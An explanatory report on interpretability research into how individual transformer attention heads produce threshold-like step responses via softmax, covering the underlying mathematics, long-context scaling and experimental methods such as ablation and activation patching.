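# Threshold and step-like behaviour of individual attention heads in transformers

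## What an attention head computes, and what counts as a step

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, digits, punctuation marks) and predicts the next token at each position. Much of its computation happens at each position separately. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position to another, and a large model has hundreds or thousands of them. Each head spreads a fixed total of attention over the positions available to it. In some heads the spread hardly depends on the text, while in others it stays nearly constant over a wide range of inputs and then changes abruptly when some property of the input, such as the difference between two numbers or the count of tokens since the last line break, passes a particular value. These abrupt changes interest researchers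 who study how trained models work, because they are one way for a network built from smooth arithmetic to make a yes-or-no distinction.

### One head, worked through

At every position the model keeps a long vector of numbers, which starts as a learned encoding of the token alone. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which applies a nonlinear function at each position separately. The heads in a layer run in parallel and each adds its own output to the residual stream, so it makes sense to study one head at a time.

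A head multiplies the residual stream at each position by three matrices to get three shorter vectors. The query represents what the position looks for, the key what it offers to be matched, and the value what the head copies from it. To find how much one position draws on another, the head takes the dot product of the first position's query with the second position's key (multiply entry by entry, then add up) and divides by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. The result is the attention score. A function called softmax then converts the scores into attention weights:

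weight on position j = exp(score of j) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all available positions

The weights are all positive and sum to 1. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. In a typical language model, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

In this example, whose numbers are illustrative, the tokens are 7, 3 and =. A head with four-entry queries and keys acts at the = sign, where its query is (2, 1, 0, 1). For each position, the last column of the table gives two entries of the vector the head would write if that position received all of the attention weight.

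| Token | Key | Dot product | Score (÷ √4) | Weight | Vector written at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | (2, 1, 3, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.844 | (7, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.114 | (3, 1) |
| = | (0, 1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | (0, 0) |

The head's output is 0.844 × (7, 1) + 0.114 × (3, 1) + 0.042 × (0, 0), or about (6.25, 0.96). The 7 scores two points higher than the 3 and gets more than seven times the weight, because softmax weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The width and position of a step follow from the same fact.

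Elhage and colleagues' main observation about heads is that where a head reads from is separable from what it writes. Queries and keys affect the output only through their dot products, so a single matrix, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, determines the scores. Values reach the residual stream only through the output matrix, so a second matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V, determines what a position contributes once its attention weight is set. They call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit.

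They worked this out on toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs. Later work has applied the same split to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's 2024 production model. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in that model that is active in rhymed verse. At the word "gleam", the head attends to the line break after the earlier word "dream". Its QK circuit matches the vowel sound at the end of the current line with a line break that followed the same sound. Its OV circuit is simpler and copies the line break it finds at the attended position, which raises the probability of a line break as the next token.

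The split is useful for studying steps, as a thought experiment by Elhage and colleagues shows. They imagine running a model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns frozen. In an attention-only model, if we ignore normalisation as they do, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens. A head whose attention pattern is held fixed can therefore pass on a jump that is already present in its input, but it can't create one.

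### Three things to plot, and why they disagree

To see how a head responds to an input property, a researcher varies that property and plots a measure of the head's behaviour against it. The measure can be the attention weight on a chosen position, the length of the head's output vector, or the projection of that vector on a chosen direction, such as the direction that makes a minus sign more likely as the next token.

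Suppose that a change earlier in the text alters the query at the = sign so that the scores of 7 and 3 trade places. The weight on the 7 falls from 0.844 to 0.114, and the output moves from (6.25, 0.96) to (3.33, 0.96), so its projection on the first entry nearly halves and its projection on the second stays the same. If both numbers had supplied the same vector, (5, 1), the weights would still trade places, but the head would write (4.79, 0.96) both times. A plot of attention would show a large switch that had no effect on the rest of the model. If the two vectors were instead (5, 0) and (−5, 0), the output would flip from (3.65, 0) to (−3.65, 0), which reverses its projection on the first entry but leaves its size unchanged. The output can also change while the attention weights stay fixed, because the head writes something different whenever the content at the attended position changes.

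With long inputs, different attention weights can give the same output in less contrived cases than that of identical vectors. The head's output is a weighted sum of one vector per position, and *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) proves that when the positions outnumber the independent directions among those vectors, the output no longer determines the weights. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) states the condition more simply, saying that if an input is longer than the head's dimension, infinitely many attention distributions yield the same prediction. For a head of 64 dimensions reading 500 tokens, the weights could shift in at least 435 independent directions while still summing to 1 and leaving the output unchanged. These results concern which weights could have produced an output, and whether a trained head's weights ever shift in those directions has to be tested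 by examining the output.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed an early remedy, which is to measure the length of each value vector after weighting and not the weight alone. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add direction to length. Their measure of what position j contributes to a head's output is the product of three factors:

contribution of j = weight on j × (length of j's vector ÷ length of the output) × cosine of the angle between the two

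The contributions sum to 1, like attention weights, but a contribution can be negative when a position's vector opposes the output. In the three-token example, the 7 contributes 94 per cent, the 3 contributes 6 per cent and the = sign contributes nothing, while their attention weights are 84, 11 and 4 per cent. To test the measure, Cunningham and Cirone deleted the value vectors that it ranked highest or lowest in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and checked how much worse the models predicted text. Their measure identified the important tokens more reliably than any of the alternatives, and raw attention weights did worst. Their plots for one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, show heads that place a large share of attention on the first token, although it contributes almost nothing to their output. Such a position is called an attention sink, and it can act as an off state for a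 head.

So a jump in attention is only a reason to look at the head's output. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line of text. For the heads that detect the end of a line, it plots both the share of attention on the last line break and the size of the head's output within the set of directions that encode how many characters remain.

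### Four shapes of response curve

A response curve is a head's attention weight or output plotted against one property of the input. Four shapes matter here.

- *Near-constant*: the curve barely moves over the whole range. In one-layer models Elhage and colleagues found a head that attends to the current or the previous token, largely regardless of what the words are.
- *Step*: the curve has two nearly flat levels, with a rise or fall between them that is narrow compared with the range of inputs. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends strongly from the last three digits of a year to its leading 1 up to 1986, and no longer does so from 1987.
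- *Window*: the curve is high only in a middle range. Gurnee and colleagues' line-end heads attend most to the last line break when a particular number of characters remains, and less on either side of it.
- *Switch*: the weight moves from one source position to another. A head that attends to the larger of two numbers shifts its weight from the second to the first as the first overtakes it.

The threshold of a step is the input value at which the curve is halfway between its two levels. Attention weights sum to 1, so a fall at one position always means a rise somewhere else. "Switch" refers to cases where a second, identifiable position receives the weight that the first one loses. In a related pattern, a head would attend to A if A is present and otherwise to B, which it could do just by scoring A's key higher. Luger and colleagues say they don't know how often heads work this way, because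 they have so far examined one pair of positions at a time, which doesn't reveal competition among keys.

The example of the years comes from Luger and colleagues, and it shows how easy it is to miss a step. The model's tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into a 1 and a three-digit remainder, so 1776 becomes 1 and 776. Typical examples of the head's attention and a breakdown of its scores into interpretable parts both suggested that the head linked the two pieces for every year in that range. The researchers found the edge at 1986 only when they varied the year in a fixed prompt, and they don't explain what causes it. Each three-digit remainder is a separate token, so the edge may reflect how the model encodes those tokens, without any comparison of their sizes.

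The same head also links the pieces of long words, and it attends from one line break to the previous one, which is how Gurnee and colleagues found it while studying line width. The shape of a head's response therefore depends on the input property and the type of prompt.

Two contrasting inputs don't establish a step either. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from the word "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an earlier, unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. When they replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the weight dropped to 0.08. They also tried the other 51 African countries and found a median weight of 0.27, well between the two values that, on their own, made the head look like an on-off switch. Because countries have no natural order, these weights don't form a curve on which a threshold could be located.

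### Steps across inputs and sudden changes in training

In this literature, "abrupt" can also describe a change during training. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tracked language models through training and observed when induction heads formed. These heads continue repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head attends to B and makes it more likely as the next token. Induction heads formed in a narrow stretch early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and over the same stretch the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When the researchers altered the architecture in a way that shifted when the heads formed, the improvement in prediction shifted with it.

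A plot of that event has the amount of training on its horizontal axis, and the model's weights differ from one point to the next. On a response curve, the trained model's weights are fixed and only the input varies. Neither kind of abruptness implies the other, so a head that formed suddenly during training may respond gradually to its input. The rest of this report covers only steps across inputs in a trained model.

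### Whether the head makes the decision

A step in a head's behaviour can arise in the head itself, when the scores change gradually and softmax makes the change abrupt. It can also arise earlier, when another component writes a jump into the residual stream that carries through to the head's scores or values. The attention plot can look the same in both cases, so finding a step does not show where it came from.

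In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found examples of both arrangements in Claude 3.5 Haiku, though with categories rather than a quantity that varies along a scale. Their method works because an attention score is a sum of products, each pairing something at the query position with something at the key position. They break the residual stream into features, which are directions that tend to correspond to a recognisable property of the text, and list the feature pairs that contribute most to the score.

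When the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the heads that pick out option B respond to a "correct answer" feature already active on the tokens for 1945. The model judges the options earlier in its computation, and these heads carry the result to the position where it answers. Kamath and colleagues could not trace how the model computes that feature.

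In the other case, the model answers yes or no to whether a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues found that one group of heads has higher attention scores when the colour at the query position suits the object at the key position, and another group has higher scores when it doesn't. These heads depend on earlier layers for the colour and the object, but compare the two themselves, in the QK circuit. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the input to their queries was enough to change the model's answer from yes to no. The researchers found no clear sign that the model first works out the right colour and then checks the stated one against it, though they call their account preliminary.

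A step can also arise after the head. For example, a head with near-constant attention might copy a number to a later position, where the MLP compares it with another number. The head's attention curve is then flat and its output varies gradually with the copied number, while the step occurs in the MLP.

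## How softmax produces flat stretches and sharp steps

In the example of 7, 3 and =, each further two-point increase in the lead would multiply the ratio between the first two weights by more than seven, but no weight can exceed 1. As one score climbs steadily past the others, its weight stays low at first, rises over a short range of scores and then levels off near 1. Two simple cases show where the rise happens and how wide it is.

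### Two positions in competition

Suppose that a head divides its attention between two positions with scores g·a and g·b. The quantities a and b are what the head compares, for instance two numbers in the text. The gain, g, is the rate at which a score changes with its quantity. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(g·a) gives

weight on the first position = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−g(a − b))) = sigmoid(g(a − b))

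The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that is close to 0 for large negative inputs, equal to one half at 0, and close to 1 for large positive inputs. The threshold is therefore at a = b, regardless of the gain.

The gain g determines how wide the step is. The sigmoid rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as its input goes from −ln 9 to ln 9 (about −2.197 to 2.197), so the weight goes from 10 to 90 per cent as a − b grows by about 4.39/g. With a gain of 0.5, this width is 8.8, so a head comparing two digits would shift its attention gradually over about half of the possible range of differences, −9 to 9. With a gain of 10, the width is 0.44, and the larger of two unequal digits always gets at least 99.99 per cent of the weight.

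If the first position also has a fixed bonus k in its score, perhaps because it is nearer, the switch happens at a − b = −k/g instead of at a = b. Other tokens don't move this threshold. They receive some of the attention, which lowers both weights, but the ratio between the two is still exp(g(a − b)), or exp(g(a − b) + k) with the bonus.

### Content against a sink

A head can also respond to a single quantity, x, if there is something for the content to compete with. Let n content positions each have the score g·x, and let an attention sink have a fixed score c. Then

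total weight on content = n·exp(g·x) ÷ (n·exp(g·x) + exp(c)) = sigmoid(g·x − c + ln n)

The width is again about 4.39/g, but the threshold is at x = (c − ln n)/g, which depends on n, the number of content positions. Each position adds an exponential to the sum, so n positions with equal scores have the same total weight as one position whose score is higher by ln n. The table gives the results for g = 10 and c = 8.

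| Content positions | Threshold | Weight on content at x = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.91 |

At x = 0.34 the head is mostly off in a short text and mostly on in a long one, although the content has the same strength in both. The step can therefore move with context length, so a threshold measured on short prompts may be wrong for long ones.

A higher gain makes the threshold shift less with length, but it narrows the step in the same proportion, so a tenfold increase in length moves the threshold by about half the step's width at any gain. In this example, the threshold drops below zero past roughly 3,000 positions. If x can't be negative, the head is then more than half on for every input.

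Trained heads will fit the formula only roughly, since their content positions rarely have equal scores. A model could also learn a sink score that rises with position and cancels the ln n term. Trained transformers can use a sink as a threshold. A later section describes a head that does this for bracket depth, and another covers proofs that some tasks require a sink.

### When a head hardly responds

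In both cases, a weight w changes with the input at the rate g·w(1 − w). This rate is small when the gain g is small or when w is close to 0 or 1, so either condition can make a head nearly constant.

When the gain is small, the scores barely depend on the input property, so the attention weights hardly change with it. Elhage and colleagues' head that attends to the current or previous token is an example. The weights also stay constant when the property raises every score by the same amount, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

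Alternatively, one score may be so far ahead that no input can change which score is highest. If one of two positions scores 10 points higher than the other, and the input can change that gap by up to 3 points in either direction, the higher-scoring position always gets more than 99.9 per cent of the weight. The head's threshold lies outside the range of the inputs.

A longer text can bring that threshold into range. Against 1,000 rivals with equal scores, a lead of 10 points is equivalent to a lead of only 10 − ln 1,000, or about 3.1, over a single rival. The same changes in the input now move the leader's weight between 52 and 99.8 per cent, so a head that looked constant on short prompts responds strongly on long ones. If the property doesn't affect the scores, adding text won't make the weights respond to it.

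### Smooth curves and true jumps

Softmax is smooth, so even a steep step is continuous. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a softmax weight can't be exactly 0 unless the model masks the position, or exactly 1 unless there is only one position. A true jump requires hard attention, an idealisation that theorists use because it is easier to reason about. In unique-hard attention, one highest-scoring position takes all the weight, while in average-hard attention, positions that tie for the highest score share it equally.

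Softmax approaches average-hard attention as the gain grows without limit. In the theoretical literature, gain is usually described in terms of temperature, which divides every score before softmax, so a low temperature means a high gain. At temperature zero, the sigmoid in the two-position case becomes a jump from 0 to 1, with a value of one half when the two scores are equal.

A steep curve can behave like a jump because tokens are discrete. If a head compares whole numbers with a gain of 10, its weight on the first number is at most 0.00005 when that number is smaller and at least 0.99995 when it is larger. Unequal whole numbers never produce a weight between those values, but a researcher can produce one by blending the internal vectors of two inputs.

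Rounding in computer arithmetic can make the jump exact. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer components, multiplying the queries by a large enough factor makes the exponentials of all scores below the maximum round to zero, so softmax and average-hard attention give identical results.

An MLP after the head can also sharpen the head's step. Yang and colleagues construct an MLP that outputs 0 for inputs up to 1/4 and 1 for inputs from 3/4 upwards, and rises linearly in between. When its input is the head's attention weight, the two levels become flat and the 10-to-90 per cent width shrinks from 4.39/g to about 1.7/g. The head still sets the threshold, but part of the sharpness comes from the MLP.

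The same paper uses scores that produce a window. To look up position t, the head gives each position j the score γ(2tj − j²), where γ is a constant. This score is a parabola in j that peaks at j = t. With γ = 3, a position well inside the text gets about 91 per cent of the weight when t equals that position, but under 5 per cent when t is one position off, because most of the weight then goes to its neighbour.

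### Limits on long inputs

In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proved that replacing one input symbol, other than the last, changes a softmax transformer's final output by at most a constant divided by the input length n. The proof relies on bounded attention scores. If every score lies between −A and A, no position can receive more than exp(2A)/(n − 1) of the weight, so the influence of any one position shrinks as the input gets longer.

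As a result, softmax attention fails on long strings at parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an even or odd number of 1s. Changing any one symbol changes the answer but hardly changes the model's output, so its predictions become no better than chance. Hahn showed that hard attention also fails on parity, but for a different reason. Fixing a small share of the symbols can keep the heads from attending to most of the others.

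These results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, and Hahn cautioned against reading them as limits on practical systems. For any maximum length, one can build a transformer that handles parity perfectly up to that length. The constant in the bound, exp(2A), can also be very large. If scores run from −5 to 5, it is about 22,000, so the bound doesn't restrict a single weight until the text is longer than about 22,000 tokens.

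Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, worked out an easier task, which is to tell whether a string of 0s and 1s begins with a 1. A head only has to attend to the first symbol. If that symbol has the score c and all others have the score 0, then

weight on the first symbol = exp(c) ÷ (exp(c) + n − 1) = sigmoid(c − ln(n − 1))

Here, a longer context makes it harder for the head to pick out a single token. With c = 5, the first symbol gets 94 per cent of the weight among 10 positions and 13 per cent among 1,000. Longer contexts do help when many tokens together have to outweigh a sink.

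Suppose that each of the other symbols also pushes the output toward 0 or 1. Chiang and Cholak showed that the first symbol is certain to outweigh them only if c is greater than ln(n − 1). Nothing in training on short strings pushes c higher than those strings require. Small transformers that Chiang and Cholak trained on strings of length 10 did hardly better than guessing on strings of length 1,000.

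Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, extended the argument to every softmax head in a standard transformer with a finite vocabulary. As the number of tokens grows, the weight on each position must fall towards zero, which they call dispersion. The weight on a sink falls too, so a head that relies on a sink to stay off can't stay off at unlimited length. The theorem doesn't cover local attention, in which a head attends only to nearby tokens.

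How soon dispersion matters depends on the spread, which is the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores. Veličković and colleagues measured it in Gemma 2B and 7B, two open models from Google, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average spread was 5.7 in the 2B model and 5.8 in the 7B model, though heads ranged from 0.1 to 32.7. With a spread of 5.7, a head can put at most 7 per cent of its weight on one token out of 4,000, but with a spread of 14.8, the largest in Gemma 2B, it can put more than 99 per cent there. At that length, only heads with a spread well above average could switch almost completely to a single token.

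Veličković and colleagues trained a model with one attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. It was right 98.6 per cent of the time on sets of 16, but only 53.8 per cent of the time on sets of 1,024. Sharpening the attention weights after training, by lowering the temperature when attention was spread out, raised accuracy on the larger sets to 57.7 per cent. Sharper attention can't help much when the wrong item has the highest score. They warn that, for this reason, setting the temperature to zero in a trained model would make its accuracy worse.

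### Scaling scores with length

To remedy this, Chiang and Cholak multiplied every score by log n. Their models then classified 1,000-symbol strings by their first symbol without error, whatever length of string they had trained on. In English-to-Vietnamese translation, the scaling made no significant difference when training and test sentences had the same range of lengths. When the model trained on short sentences and translated long ones, the scaling raised its BLEU score, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, from 11.4 to 12.4.

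The derivation for content against a sink shows why this can help. If both the content scores and the sink score are multiplied by ln n, the total weight on content becomes

sigmoid((g·x − c + 1) · ln n)

The threshold is now (c − 1)/g, which no longer depends on n. The width is 4.39/(g·ln n), so it shrinks as the text grows. If g and c are set to match the earlier example at n = 10, the threshold stays at 0.57 for every length, and the width falls from 0.44 at 10 positions to 0.15 at 1,000.

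Hard attention also requires a gain that grows with the input length n. For one position to get 99 per cent of the weight, its score must exceed each of the others by about 6.8 when there are 10 positions and 11.5 when there are 1,000. Yang and colleagues proved a general version for whole transformers. If the highest score always leads the others by at least γ, and the numbers in the input vectors don't grow with n, a gain proportional to (1/γ)·log(n/γ) is enough to keep the output close to that of average-hard attention.

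In many published constructions, γ shrinks as the text gets longer, so the gain has to rise much faster. A proof that a hard-attention transformer can do a task therefore doesn't automatically apply to a softmax transformer. For example, *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) extends its hard-attention result to softmax only for inputs up to a certain length.

Since 2025, several groups have tested length scaling on larger models. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) multiplies the scores by s·ln n, where the model learns s. Models trained with this scaling from the start handle long texts better, and existing models switched to it improve less. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) found that this scaling helped models retrieve a passkey from long text with almost every position encoding it tested.

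*Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) compared three scaling settings on the similar task of finding a fact in a long text. Without scaling, the model performed poorly on texts longer than those it had trained on. A constant factor of 1.5 helped, and a factor that grew with the logarithm of the position helped most. The sink formula gives the same order for the stability of the threshold, since a constant factor only slows its drift while a logarithmic one stops it. The experiments measured retrieval but did not track the thresholds of individual heads.

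Theorists disagree about the right rate of growth. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified model and found a critical factor of log n. Much weaker scaling makes all tokens collapse towards the same direction, while much stronger scaling makes each token attend only to itself, so that no information moves between tokens. They take this to justify the logarithmic scaling in YaRN, a method for extending a model's context, and in the Qwen models.

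*Scale-invariant attention* (Anson, Wang and Aitchison, 2025) starts from a different requirement, that both the total attention and its sparsity should stay balanced between near and distant stretches of text as the context grows. It assumes that the scores follow a Gaussian distribution and derives a change to them that depends on position. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) notes that such Gaussian models point to a rate of √(log n), whereas models with fixed scores point to log n. With the slower rate, the threshold in the sink example would still drift, but less, falling from 0.57 at 10 positions to about 0.40 at 1,000.

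### Whether attention can threshold a feature inside a token

Flat stretches and sharp transitions also appear in a model's activations as a whole. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found regions where small changes to the residual stream barely affect the output, separated by boundaries where the output is highly sensitive. *Activation Plateaus* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar pattern: as one input is gradually blended into another, the model's later activations hardly change for most of the blend, but change rapidly somewhere in the middle.

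The post attributes these plateaus to MLPs. In the discussion that followed, one participant argued that attention couldn't contribute much to them, because softmax is nonlinear only across positions. An attention weight multiplies a token's whole vector by a single number, so it can scale the vector but can't threshold one feature within it. The reply was that a feature can affect one of the attention scores. When that score is far below the others, its weight is near 0, and when it is far above them, its weight is near 1, so the head's output has plateaus.

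An attention head can produce a step in the strength of a feature inside a token, but only if at least two positions compete for attention. If only one position is available, softmax gives it a weight of 1 whatever features it has. Suppose there are two earlier tokens, and let f be the strength of a feature at the position where the head acts. Suppose also that f changes the query so that the first token's score, which starts k below the second's, gains g·f on it. Ignoring normalisation, the first token's weight is then sigmoid(g·f − k), with a threshold at f = k/g. The values come from the earlier tokens and don't depend on f, so the output moves between two fixed vectors as f changes.

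The result is different if the feature belongs to the token being attended to and the head also copies it. Against a sink of score c, the output is f × sigmoid(g·f − c), which is close to zero well below the threshold and keeps growing with f above it. The head acts as a gate, and the curve is flat on one side only. To get a second flat level, the head would have to write something that doesn't depend on f.

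A single head is also more limited than an MLP, which applies a separate nonlinearity to each of its neurons. The head has only one weight for each position it reads, so applying ten independent thresholds to ten features of the same token would take several heads.

According to the reply, blending the vectors at one position changes its scores with earlier positions linearly, because only the query changes. The position's score with itself changes quadratically, because its query and key both change, so its attention to itself can rise and then fall. A plateau in such an experiment therefore needn't have the simple sigmoid shape.

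The two participants disagreed less about the models actually studied than it seems from their arguments. The one who replied accepted that attention had not turned out to cause the plateaus in those models.

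## How researchers detect and test a step in a head

The sigmoid formulas predict a response curve from known scores. With a trained head, a researcher has to work backwards from the response curve to the scores. Researchers usually vary one property of the input, plot the head's response, trace the attention scores back to features, and then intervene to see what depends on the head.

The example below uses an invented head and made-up numbers to illustrate the whole procedure. A model reads "The engine is at 87 degrees. The warning light is" and continues with "on" or "off". At the last word, one head divides its attention between the number and the first token of the prompt, which serves as an attention sink.

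### Sweeping one property

The researcher varies the temperature in the prompt from 60 to 99 and keeps everything else the same. In this model every number in that range is a single token, so the later words keep their positions. Extending the range to 100 would add a digit and perhaps a token, and the head might respond to that instead of the temperature.

| Temperature | 60 | 70 | 76 | 78 | 80 | 82 | 84 | 90 | 99 |
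|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on number minus score on sink | −11.0 | −5.5 | −2.2 | −1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Weight on number | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

To summarise the curve, the researcher fits a sigmoid with adjustable levels:

weight = low + (high − low) × sigmoid(g(x − t))

Here x is the temperature, t is the threshold, g is the gain, and low and high are the two flat levels. For this head the levels are 0 and 1, the threshold is 80 and the gain is 0.55 per degree, which gives a 10-to-90 per cent width of 8 degrees. A fitting program returns a threshold for almost any rising curve, so it's worth checking that the sweep reaches both flat levels and that a straight line fits worse.

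The score differences in the table rise steadily by 0.55 per degree, so the step comes from softmax. If the difference had been −5 up to 79 degrees and 5 from 80 degrees, the jump would already have been in the head's input. A researcher who has only the attention weights can still calculate the score difference, because it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two weights.

### Curves that mislead

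Plots that average over many prompts can hide a step. Suppose ten wordings of the warning-light prompt each give the same curve, 8 degrees wide, but with thresholds spaced every 2 degrees from 71 to 89. The average curve is then about 17 degrees wide, and a sigmoid fitted to it would give less than half the true gain. The error is worse for very sharp steps, because the width of the average curve then depends almost entirely on the spread of the thresholds. Researchers can avoid this error by fitting each prompt separately and aligning the curves by their thresholds before averaging them.

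Coarse bins can make a gradual change look like a step. A head with a gain of only 0.11 would raise its weight gradually, from 0.10 at 60 degrees to 0.89 at 99. If the researcher sorts the prompts into "below 80" and "80 or above", the plot has two bars at about 0.27 and 0.73, which look like a step at 80. Moving the bin boundary to 75 would move the apparent threshold to 75.

A histogram of attention weights with one peak near 0 and another near 1 can also suggest a switch where there is none. The same histogram would result if half of the prompts were weather reports, where the head ignores the number, and half were engine reports, where it always attends to it, even though the temperature would have no effect in either group. A gentle slope can also produce two peaks if most of the temperatures in the sample are very low or very high. Sweeping the temperature within a single prompt rules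 out both explanations.

### Tracing the score to features

Once the curve is established, the next task is to find out what raises the score. Kamath and colleagues' method of splitting a score into contributions from pairs of features, which they call QK attribution, does this. With a constant bias and an error term for whatever the features miss, the full sum is

score = sum over pairs (i, j) of [strength of feature i at query × strength of feature j at key × match(i, j)] + bias and error terms

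The match between two features is a fixed number computed from the head's W_QK matrix, including the usual division by √d. The terms add up exactly to the score. For the invented head, which has a sink score of 6, the terms might look like this.

| Contribution to the score on the number | At 70 degrees | At 90 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Query "a warning is expected" × key "high temperature" | 1.0 | 11.0 |
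| Query "a warning is expected" × key "number" | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| All other pairs, bias and error | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 11.5 |

The first pair accounts for almost all of the change. The researcher can plot the strength of the "high temperature" feature against the temperature. If the strength grows steadily, the head turns that gradual increase into a step. If the feature is absent up to 79 and at full strength from 80, an earlier component has already produced the step.

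Real attention scores usually depend on more than one pair of features. Kamath and colleagues studied a prompt in which Claude 3.5 Haiku has to repeat the name "Aunt Mary Sue", and found at least two pairs that contributed independently. A "Mary" feature at the query matched a "the token after Mary" feature at the key, and a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at the query matched the same feature at the key. When several pairs contribute, suppressing one may only shift the threshold to a different input value without removing the step.

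A larger limitation is that the method explains individual scores, while a threshold depends on how scores compare. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the features that keep attention away from other positions. For a switch between two known positions, a researcher can instead compute the list for both and subtract one from the other. The threshold is where the difference crosses zero. The basic method also misses the contribution of position encodings that affect the score without passing through the residual stream. Even so, it can help researchers find heads that respond to quantities, and it helped Gurnee and colleagues find the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that detect the end of a line.

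### Ablation

Attribution shows what goes into a score, but it doesn't establish that the model uses the result. For example, *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, compares two heads in the first layer whose attention is equally concentrated on a few positions. Removing one had a large effect on the model, while removing the other did not.

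Ablation tests whether a model's behaviour depends on a head. The simplest version replaces the head's output with zeros, and a common alternative uses its average output over many prompts. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) prefers resampling, which substitutes the head's output from another prompt chosen at random, because zeros and averages can both put the model in a state that no real text produces. This problem is especially serious for a head with a step. If half of the prompts are above the threshold, the average falls halfway between the head's low and high outputs, a value the head almost never produces in normal use.

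The results also depend on where the researcher intervenes in the computation. In most implementations, a layer joins its heads' outputs end to end, then mixes them by multiplying by an output matrix. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) tested a natural programming mistake, zeroing a head's share of the numbers after this mixing instead of before it. On a copying task in a model with 144 heads, the mistaken and correct versions gave almost unrelated estimates of how much each head mattered (a correlation of 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

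With the correct version, the ranking of heads was nearly the same on two separate datasets. The five heads chosen on the first dataset also had much larger effects on the second than matched control heads did. The paper concludes that an ablation result needs both checks, along with a continuous measure of performance that hasn't reached its minimum or maximum.

For the invented head, the researcher repeats the temperature sweep with the head ablated. If the model answers "off" at every temperature, it needs the head to answer "on". This doesn't show whether the head compares the temperature with a limit, passes on the result of an earlier comparison, or does something else. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) makes the same point about ablation screens, which identify heads that matter for a behaviour but don't assign them a role.

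If the model still switches from "off" to "on" at 80, the head may be irrelevant, or another head may do the same job. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that when two components are redundant, removing either one has little effect, and only removing both reveals that they matter. A second head can also take over after the first stops attending. Kamath and colleagues suspect this happened in their experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they had to alter roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the heads to change a prediction. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough.

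### Activation patching

In activation patching, the researcher replaces a head's output with its output on a contrasting prompt. For the invented head, the researcher runs the model on the 90-degree prompt, saves the head's output, and inserts it into a run on the 70-degree prompt. If the answer changes from "off" to "on", the head's output is enough to change the decision.

The researcher can then patch the attention pattern and the values separately. With the pattern from the 90-degree prompt and the values from the 70-degree prompt, the head attends to the number but copies information about a cool engine. If the model still outputs "on", the attention pattern determines the answer. If the output changes to "on" only when the values also come from the 90-degree prompt, later layers probably use the temperature information that the head copies.

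A patch could also succeed for reasons unrelated to the circuit, such as the disturbance caused by inserting foreign activations. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two controls to check for this. The first takes the replacement activations from a prompt that follows the same rule with different, random tokens, which tests whether the effect depends on the particular tokens. The second patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. The paper attributes the effect to the circuit only if the matched patch has a larger effect than both controls.

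Neither control shows where in the model a decision happens. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) studies models whose prompts contain contradictory examples. Some heads detect the conflict, and later heads resolve it. Patching the early heads with activations from a consistent prompt removes the conflict before it reaches the later heads. The output improves, so the early heads appear to have resolved the conflict. Similarly, patching a head that only passes the temperature to later layers would change the warning light, even if the comparison with 80 happened ten layers later.

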